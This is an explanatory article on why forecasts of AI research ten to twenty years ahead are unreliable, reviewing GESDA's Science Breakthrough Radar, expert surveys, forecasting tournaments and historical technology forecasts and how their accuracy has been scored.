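# Why forecasts of the next 10 to 20 years of AI research are unreliable, and what can still be predicted

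## What is a long-range forecast of AI research, and who doubts that it can be made?

A long-range forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) research is a claim about what AI researchers will have built, or how their field will work, ten or more years from now. Governments, companies and research funders want such forecasts because laws, training programmes and power stations take years to prepare. The forecast range is the time between the day a forecast is made and the date it describes, so a claim made in 2026 about 2046 has a range of 20 years.

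Some organisations that publish long-range forecasts of AI also warn that the field moves too fast for anyone to see much beyond a decade. They still project narrower trends, sometimes over 25 years. This is partly a contradiction, but "the future of AI" covers several quantities, and forecasters have found some harder to predict than others.

### Four things a forecast can be about

Forecasts of capability, meaning what AI systems will be able to do, get most of the attention, and some have been badly wrong. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The 2.3% figure comes from If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a companion page to a book that warns against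 building superhuman AI.

Other forecasts predict which approach to building AI will lead the field. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, leads today, but researchers have argued for years about whether bigger networks will keep bringing better results. The ten-year forecast in *Advanced AI*, which the Geneva foundation GESDA compiled from scientists' expectations in 2023, includes two possible outcomes without favoring either. Either the models would outgrow the available hardware and data, and researchers would turn to new designs, or making the models larger would be enough to give them the abilities they still lacked.

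How widely people use AI is a separate matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives one precedent for slow change and one for fast. Language models largely drafted the report, and RAND's researchers checked it. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months. A forecaster who relied on the electricity precedent would have greatly underestimated the number of users, but could still turn out to be right about productivity.

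That leaves the resources that go into AI research, above all compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, the European think tank CFG says training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and calls the trend remarkably consistent. If so, someone who measured the rate a few years in and assumed it would continue would have forecast training compute well for years afterwards.

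Confusing these quantities causes much false disagreement. Sarma and colleagues describe a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be correct, because the computer scientist is predicting when the first system will work and the economist when AI will affect society. Resources are the most predictable of these quantities, but not the one most people want to know about. Sarma and colleagues leave them to a footnote because, although inputs are comparatively easy to observe, a given amount of compute does not determine what the resulting system can do.

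### How people make forecasts, and how to score them

The simplest method is the expert survey, which pools many specialists' answers to the same questions. Surveys of AI researchers often cover high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060; a year later, Sarma and colleagues report, the median was 2047. In the later survey, the median for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116. Large samples show what a field believes, but not whether that belief is stable or would be the same if the questions were worded differently.

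In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in rounds. After each round they see a summary of the pooled answers, comment on it, and may change their minds. They usually take part anonymously, so that nobody has to defer to the most eminent participant. In a forecasting tournament, people compete on questions with a closing date and a definite answer, and the organisers score them. In trend extrapolation, a forecaster measures a past rate of change and projects it forward, without needing a panel.

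Scenario writers practice foresight, which means exploring several possible futures to prepare for them, rather than predicting one. For example, the British government's science office, GO-Science (2023), drew on more than 50 experts to describe a range of possible situations for AI up to 2030, so that policymakers could plan for more than one.

Only some of this work can be marked right or wrong. A forecaster has good calibration if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Take two events that both happened:

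- Forecast of 80%: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Forecast of 2.3%: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

The average is about 0.50, where zero is perfect and answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25. One miss doesn't prove poor calibration, since events with a true probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 tries. It takes many settled forecasts to tell bad luck from bad judgement, and a 25-year forecast made in 2023 can't be scored until 2048. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They add that good scores on short-range questions do not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

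### GESDA's doubts, and the forecasts it made anyway

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), the foundation behind the 2023 forecasts, started work in 2019 to give diplomats early notice of scientific change. Its main product is the Science Breakthrough Radar, a regular collection of what scientists expect in their own fields 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. For the first edition, staff held 25 workshops with 104 scientists, divided each topic into four research areas and discussed likely developments over each period (GESDA, 2022). By the 2026 edition, GESDA had more than 30 standing committees of researchers doing this.

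GESDA also surveys scientists more widely. In 2022 it wrote to 8,680 experts, and 743 (8.6%) replied, although GESDA printed the response rate as 6.3%. It acknowledged that most respondents were experienced researchers in Europe and North America, and that they were not representative of their fields. From the replies it calculated an "anticipation potential" for each topic, a weighted average of ratings for timing, public awareness and likely impact. A high score means that a topic deserves discussion now, but the score is not a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from it.

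The AI chapter of 2023 contains the clearest statement of doubt. GESDA wrote that predictions about AI 25 years ahead "have become incredibly difficult". If performance kept rising with scale, it said, AI would probably become superhuman in every domain and begin to improve itself, "leading to runaway progress that is impossible to forecast". If scale ran into fundamental barriers, deep learning would remain a powerful tool and researchers would combine it with other approaches. GESDA called progress impossible to forecast only in the first case, and it did not estimate which case was more likely.

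The web version of this chapter is undated, but the doubts in it date from 2023, the first year of the chatbot boom. GESDA's introduction to the chapter places the arrival of capable public chatbots "last year", and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The surrounding chapters also match the contents list of GESDA (2023), including a chapter on unconventional computing that was new that year, and differ from the list in GESDA's *2024 Edition* (2024).

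In the same chapter, GESDA projected several narrower developments without much hesitation. Within five years, the number of devices able to run simple AI models would increase dramatically, and companies would learn far more from sensors in machinery and supply chains. Within ten years, AI that handles many kinds of data would bring breakthroughs in precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient. Within 25 years, adding AI to almost any device would be trivial.

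These projections contain no numbers, so a claim like "increases dramatically" is very hard to prove wrong. They also assume that the runaway branch, in which AI improves itself at a pace nobody can forecast, will not happen. If it did, there would be no reason to expect sensors and medicine to continue along their old paths. The projections are therefore conditional forecasts, which hold only if a certain condition is met, but GESDA did not state the condition.

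GESDA unveiled its 2026 edition at a summit in October 2025 (Heilprin, *First Day 2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit*, 2025). GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* still warns that it is "extraordinarily difficult to know what's coming next", except that a smooth continuation of current trajectories is unlikely. Yet the forecasts in GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence* are worded more confidently than before. They run to 25 years and are written in the present tense, without qualification. For example, robots and other AI systems with bodies achieve "human-like capabilities", and AI systems begin to contribute basic principles to science. The timeline no longer includes the 2023 warnings or the branch about runaway self-improvement. The remaining caution is in the commentary, where GESDA calls major advances in AI that models the physical world "highly uncertain".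 Neither text suggests that forecasting had become easier in two years. GESDA had appointed a new committee for AI, and the change of tone may reflect little more than the change of people.

In the foreword to its summit report, GESDA (2025) notes that the 2021 Radar anticipated conversational AI a year before ChatGPT took off. This is one success, picked out afterwards, and a fair score would count all of the roughly 216 entries in the first edition (18 topics, each with four research areas and three time ranges). A correct forecast one year ahead is also poor evidence about forecasts 25 years ahead. GESDA (2025) announced that it had set up an outside committee to examine the Radar and its methodology, with a formal meeting planned for February 2026.

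### Doubt as a principle and doubt about AI

Some of this scepticism has little to do with AI. People who work in foresight tend to deny that anyone can predict the future, whatever the subject. The introduction to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), an annual exercise by an American think tank, treats this as a tenet of the discipline and recommends preparing for a range of futures instead. GESDA's *About the Science Breakthrough Radar* says that the trends it covers "are not absolute predictions". That disclaimer applies to all 43 subjects of the 2026 edition, including fungal biology, so it isn't evidence that AI is unusually hard to predict.

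The doubts specific to AI arise because the field moves quickly and because AI may speed up research itself. At the opening of GESDA's October 2026 summit, its president, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, said that research that used to take years now takes months, weeks or even days (La Télé, *L'IA et les records de vitesse de la science*, 2026). If that is even roughly true of AI research, a decade may soon bring far more change than it used to.

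Sarma and colleagues take a more moderate position. They decline to give a date for human-level AI because a precise date would mislead, and they advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios for planning. But they think compute trends and investment have predictive value, because compute trends follow from the economics of hardware and investors are making informed bets with their own money.

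### Twelve experts on computing in 2040

*Interlinked Computing in 2040* (Weir, Dyson and colleagues, 2024), a small Delphi study led from Lancaster University, shows where a panel of experts agreed and where they disagreed. The researchers interviewed nine futurists, technology executives and other specialists for about an hour each. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, compared findings and drew up 36 forecasts. In the second round, the nine experts commented on these by form or in another interview, and three newcomers joined them. The researchers then examined five forecasts closely. The counts below leave out experts who had no opinion or were unsure.

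| Forecast for 2040 | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Competition will have led developers to cut corners on AI safety | 12 of 12 |
| People will trade ownership of web assets through cryptographic tokens | 10 of 10 |
| AI-made content will make it harder to tell truth from fiction | 8 of 10 |
| Organisations will be less able to tell accidents from attacks | 5 of 7 |
| Quantum computing will only be starting to have an impact | 3 of 7 |

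The panel's unanimous verdict on safety is too vague to score in 2040, because "cutting corners" has no threshold. Two experts thought an AI incident with a million deaths was a reasonable expectation by 2040. Others disagreed, though several suggested many smaller incidents, of perhaps ten thousand deaths each. In their closing summary, Weir and colleagues gloss over this disagreement and word the forecast more strongly, as corner-cutting that "will have led to major disasters".

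Experts disagreed with the forecasts in three ways. Some accepted a forecast but expected a different date, some accepted it but doubted that it would matter much, and some expected an incompatible outcome. Those who rejected the quantum forecast either thought the technology would arrive sooner or expected little use of it.

So the panel found it easier to agree on a direction than on a date or a size. That fits the idea that timing is the hard part, but it is weak evidence. The lead author recruited the panel starting with personal contacts, the interviews took place during a wave of media interest in generative AI, and one expert said AI-made misinformation was already happening. It is easy to agree about something already under way, and even agreement that is harder to reach doesn't show that a forecast is accurate.

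### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong sceptical claim is that nobody can say anything useful about AI research more than ten years ahead. The weak claim is that nobody can predict when AI capabilities will arrive that far ahead, but that some narrower trends remain predictable. GESDA's warnings lean towards the strong claim, but its 25-year projections make sense only if the weak one is right. Sarma and colleagues stay close to the weak claim throughout.

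A few forecasts would refute the strong claim if they were made more than ten years ahead, were specific enough to be wrong, and were more accurate than a simple guess. The weak claim is harder to test, because its defenders can always point to a trend described so loosely that no outcome could contradict it. A fair test needs trends with numbers and dates, and a count of the misses as well as the hits.

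## How did earlier forecasts of 10 to 30 years turn out?

In AI's most quoted long-range forecast, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the sentence to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original texts of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Either way, the deadline had passed by 1985, and no machine was then close to being able to do all human work.

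Simon's prediction is less rash in context. He was writing about the division of labour, and he went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind. But the context softens only the economic claim, because Simon also said that machines would be technically capable of any human job, and he was wrong about that by decades.

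Simon's forecast about chess turned out better. In a 1957 talk, he predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970, he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his earlier guess.

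Good and Simon were not typical, though. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first group was wrong, but the largest group had chosen the most distant option. Muehlhauser also found that some of the most extreme quotations are doubtful. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". John McCarthy, another founder, told a reporter in 1977 that success would take five to 500 years, a forecast that has not been refuted, mainly because its range is so wide.

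### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A few famous quotations make a poor sample of past forecasts, because people remember the boldest ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities.

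Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if a forecaster gave it a 50% probability, and the median answer for a group of experts. Some wording was ambiguous, so he had to guess. "In about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" may mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule can put them 50 years apart.

The resulting dates varied widely, with some experts' predictions 50 years apart, but there was some clustering. Of 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had similar time horizons. A cynical explanation is that forecasters prefer dates about twenty years away, which are close enough to make their work seem important but far enough away to spare them embarrassment.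 Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering among experts only weak evidence of such a preference.

They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and it failed. Of 55 forecasters whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of their own expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala had reasonably expected experts to do badly. People develop sound judgement on tasks that repeat and quickly show them their mistakes, and forecasting the first human-level AI does neither. But their best-known result, that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable forecasts, rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column identifying experts. It did have a column marking 62 predictions that relied on "expert authority", meaning roughly that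 the forecaster gave no argument beyond expert intuition. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' occupation. The table lists researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, separately from other AI researchers.

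| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts differ. AGI researchers were the most optimistic about the near future. This could be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

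AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, cleaned the collection to produce its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey medians and repeated predictions by the same person, and added a few missing predictions, which reduced the 95 entries to 65. The bias in public statements is harder to repair. When AI Impacts compared them with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. People are more likely to make a public prediction when they have something exciting to announce, so a collection of these statements makes the field look more optimistic than it is.

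In the cleaned data, forecasts made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away. The exceptions were six forecasts from before 1980, all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If forecasts keep giving the same number of years, the predicted date moves a year later every year, and most of the earlier forecasts must be wrong, though the later ones may still be right. The median predicted date is 2030, so at least half of the forecasts have not yet reached their predicted dates. The forecasters disagreed too much for most of them to be right, but the data can't show that all of them were wrong.

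### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Forecasts about technology in general have scored better. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with scientific backgrounds each rate every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. Muehlhauser (2016) describes this method in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

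About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best included cheap worldwide communication, direct satellite broadcasts to homes and pervasive business use of computers. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this to the fact that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave Kahn and Wiener a trend to follow. This is more encouraging for forecasts of the resources behind AI than for forecasts of its capabilities.

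The 80% may also be partly due to easy questions. Many large companies already used computers in 1967, so predicting "pervasive business use" took little foresight. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 items, so we can't tell how much Kahn and Wiener knew that their contemporaries didn't.

Their confidence is easier to fault. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. They also printed a second list of "less likely" innovations and described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which covers probabilities from about 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have put the items on the main list above 83%. Suppose they gave each item exactly 83%, and 45% of them happened. The Brier score would then be:

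0.45 × (0.83 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.83 − 0)² ≈ 0.39

That is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. So a list can contain many good ideas and still mislead anyone who trusts its stated confidence.

The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same 100 forecasts. He judged that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and that another 25% were close. By his count, Kahn and Wiener were right about half the time, or about three-quarters of the time if the close forecasts count as right.

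Older forecasts did no better. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts in a technology predicted its future no better than other people did, and forecasts about the effects of technology were less accurate than forecasts about the technology itself. AI forecasters often want to predict both, and on this record they have less reason to be confident about AI's effects on jobs or politics than about AI itself.

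### Military technology in 2020

The most favourable evidence comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took predictions about warfare in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. They reworded these as 81 short statements, for example that an army would use an unmanned ground vehicle as a scout. Ten senior army scientists graded the statements in their own areas from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and at least four of them graded each statement.

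The average was 0.76. Statements about information technology, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Forecasts about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Albright had found the same pattern in forecasts made three decades earlier.

An accuracy of 76% at 20 to 30 years would sink the strong sceptical claim, at least for technology in general. But several choices made high marks easier to get:

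- Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess, which is sensible, but it means that the score covers only the clearest part of what the forecasters wrote.
- A technology counted as available if anyone in any developed country had sold it, used it experimentally or tested a complete working system. No army had to have adopted it.
- Graders could give partial credit, and had to guess what a brief or ambiguous statement from the 1990s had meant.
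- Technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them cost nothing.

Kott and Perconti call that last omission a far more profound limitation than the others. Army forecasters of the early 1990s, for example, missed the World Wide Web. Under this method, a forecaster who correctly predicts ten minor inventions but misses the web would still get a perfect score.

The list also contains forecasts that contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on any aircraft or ground vehicle. They can't both be right, but one very probably is. The more contradictory forecasts a collection contains, the less useful its average accuracy is to a planner who has to act on one forecast.

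Kott and Perconti also report two higher scores: 81% of statements were graded at least half true, and 89% pointed to a promising and active area of research, whether or not the technology existed. By the second standard, a 1990s forecast of commercial fusion power by 2020 could count as a success, because governments and companies still fund fusion research and are making progress.

Some choices counted against the forecasts. The researchers deleted qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made", which turned conditional forecasts into unconditional ones. They also published two years before the deadline, when a few more technologies might still have arrived in time. The difference between information and physical technology is more reliable than the overall score, since the same graders applied the same rules to both. It could still be partly due to wording, if the forecasts about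 sensors happened to be easier to satisfy.

### Karnofsky and Luu disagree about futurists

In 2022, an open dispute arose over how much grading can change a forecaster's score. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to people who dismiss long-range forecasts of AI because they think earlier futurists did so badly. He wanted forecasters who hadn't been selected for being right, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction.

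Arb collected about a third of that non-fiction and marked each prediction as right, wrong, or neither (ambiguous or a near miss). Karnofsky kept only the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and left the ambiguous ones and near misses out of his percentages. The last column of the table shows the results if those excluded predictions all count as failures.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | Strictest score |
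|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens, but he also expected transport to hover a foot or two off the ground. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was really bad, with one success in 17 difficult predictions. Overall, Karnofsky concluded that casual guesses about the distant future are right often enough to be worth something, and that modern AI forecasts, which involve far more work, deserve at least as much trust.

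Dan Luu, an engineer and essayist, came to a much harsher conclusion. Luu graded predictions by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, taking each prediction as written. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had been too vague to score. Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who grades him. A business associate had credited him with 86% accuracy, citing a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. Luu graded the same list, found 59 predictions clear enough to rate, and judged four of them correct.

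Luu has three complaints about Karnofsky's figures. The first is that near misses should be counted in the total as misses. The second is that Arb gave full marks to passages that predict nothing, including a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. The third is that Karnofsky misread the evidence on Kurzweil. Volunteers had rated 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, each rating a different selection, and Karnofsky's figures for Kurzweil came from pooling all their votes. Luu instead averaged the votes for each prediction, and found that three predictions rounded to "true" and 32 to "false".

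Luu's method averages the raters' scores, which can hide a majority verdict when raters disagree. But the method is equally strict about rating predictions true or false, and Luu still found ten times as many false predictions as true ones. Luu therefore has the stronger argument about Kurzweil. The correction is smaller for the science-fiction writers. Even if every doubtful case counts as a failure, Asimov and Clarke got more than a third of their predictions right, although Luu would also reject some of those marked right.

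Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a forecast is for. Karnofsky wants to know whether people can say anything non-obvious about the distant future that has a reasonable chance of being right, and a success rate of 35 to 45% on interesting claims is enough to show that they can. That rate is too low for Luu, who wants readers to be able to rely on what a futurist tells them.

Luu also doubts that modern AI forecasts improve on earlier ones as much as Karnofsky thinks. Stating probabilities helps only if the forecaster understands what goes into them. Luu's example is a model that Karnofsky summarised of when AI will transform the economy. According to Luu, the chance of that happening by 2100 ranges from 34% if computers stop improving to 88% if computing power becomes unlimited. The estimate of future computing power, a crucial input, came from people who were not hardware specialists.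 The forecasters whom Luu found more accurate, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their subject in detail. But Luu picked them from memory because they had done well, so their success doesn't indicate how often such experts are right.

### Getting the event right and the year wrong

Nearly all the high scores in these studies come from tests that didn't require precise dates. Kahn and Wiener's predictions counted as correct if the innovation appeared at any time within 33 years. Most of the science-fiction writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time range of that writer's dated predictions.

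Forecasts score much lower when they have to get the date right. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 test of forecasts that named the year of an event. A forecast succeeded only if it missed by no more than 30% of the forecast range, so an event forecast 20 years ahead had to happen between year 14 and year 26. About 38% of forecasts with a range of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with a longer range. Kott and Perconti's own figure of 76% is more than five times that 14%. The two studies cover different technologies, so timing can't explain the whole gap, but it is the most obvious difference in what counted as success.

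Kurzweil's forecasts from 1999 fit this pattern. According to Karnofsky's summary, his forecasts about 2009 were true about as often as false, but those about 2019 were false almost three times as often as true. The 2009 ratings are equivalent to about three people marking the whole list, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some of the failed forecasts were just too early. Kurzweil expected telephones to translate between languages in the early 2000s, which Luu rightly marked wrong, but phone makers now build live call translation into ordinary handsets.

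Two prominent long-range documents by AI researchers cover periods that still have years to run. The first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", appeared in 2016 and covered eight areas of city life. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) summarises the report's forecast that AI could greatly improve daily life and benefit economies, and would also create profound social and ethical challenges. That forecast has held up so far, but it was so broad that almost any course of events would have confirmed it. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) covers a period that ends in 2039. A roadmap also proposes work, so its success will depend partly on whether anyone funds that work.

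Forecasters have erred in both directions, so readers can't correct for their errors by shifting every date the same way. Simon and Good expected progress too early, but the forecasts in the 2013 test came too early about as often as too late, and the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a mathematics gold medal by 2025 underestimated the pace of progress. Adding a decade or two to every forecast, the natural correction after Simon and Good, would have made the superforecasters' error worse.

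## How accurate have forecasts of AI been since 2016?

Forecasts made since 2016 are easier to check than earlier ones, because many of them gave probabilities and dates for events that other people could verify. Most of the forecasts that have come due looked one to six years ahead, so they are much better evidence of how well people can predict next year's AI models than of how well they can predict anything in the 2030s.

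### Researchers did well in 2016 and badly in 2022

In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Part of the survey covered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, writing simple Python code and winning the World Series of Poker. Respondents estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it within a year of choosing to try.

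Levermore (2023) scored the median forecasts six and a half years later and judged that AI could do 10 of the 32 tasks. The researchers' probabilities implied about nine, so they had the overall pace nearly right. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

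A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose someone had given every task the same 31% chance, which is the share that AI did manage:

(10/32) × (0.31 − 1)² + (22/32) × (0.31 − 0)² ≈ 0.21

Nobody could have known the 31% in advance, and Levermore's habit of rounding probabilities down made the researchers' score slightly worse. The researchers also had some idea which tasks would come first, since shuffling their forecasts at random among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31. But their individual probabilities were inaccurate enough to cancel out that advantage.

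Alexander was more impressed in the 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, counting six tasks that had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six that were late. The researchers had correctly expected AI to write good high-school essays in 2023. Their worst miss, which became clear only later, was expecting AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066, some forty years too late.

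AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 and got 738 responses. Alexander found that AI had managed nine of the 32 tasks by mid-2023, all sooner than the new median forecasts. Any task managed by then would have been early, because the earliest median date was 2024. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If their probabilities had been sound, only about three of the 32 tasks should have come that early.

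AI had already done some of the tasks by the time of the survey. A program called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach that standard in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and could do five more of the tasks, which respondents had expected to take another four to ten years.

The two surveys asked researchers in the same field identically worded questions, though only 45 people answered both. Alexander suspects that researchers without a detailed view of a task name a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Between the surveys, the median forecast date moved three years later, about halfway between staying fixed and staying the same number of years away. Someone who always answers "six years" will be right if the event happens six years after the first survey, but would give the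 same answer if asked again just before it happened. The good result from 2016 may owe a fair amount to this kind of luck.

### The tournament of 2022

In the same year, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the organisers, the tournament ran in four stages over four months and rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. The organisers have scored 38 of the 172 questions and report the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

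The table shows the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved. The first three rows are benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks used to compare AI models.

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
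| Mathematical Olympiad gold standard by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as four yes-or-no events, these forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The four misses are closer to one large error than to four independent ones, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong.

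Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change, and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited the simple rules.

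The participants underestimated progress in AI, but not in technology generally. They were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

### One year ahead: the AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. The benchmarks included FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a score of 1 means matching a solution by human experts.

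| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | too fast |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too slow |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too slow |
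| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | too fast |

The FrontierMath forecast was very close to the actual result, but it was easier to make than it appears from the table. OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to 24% at about the time of the survey, and the organisers updated the reference scores some weeks after the survey opened, so at least some respondents were forecasting a rise from 24% to 40%.

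The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was out of date. By Epoch AI's estimate, the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many respondents who explained their forecasts had assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still more than a third too low, because actual revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents underestimated this growth even though they expected AI to advance very quickly and were forecasting only one year ahead.

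They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is about 0.26, roughly the same as answering 50% to every question, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

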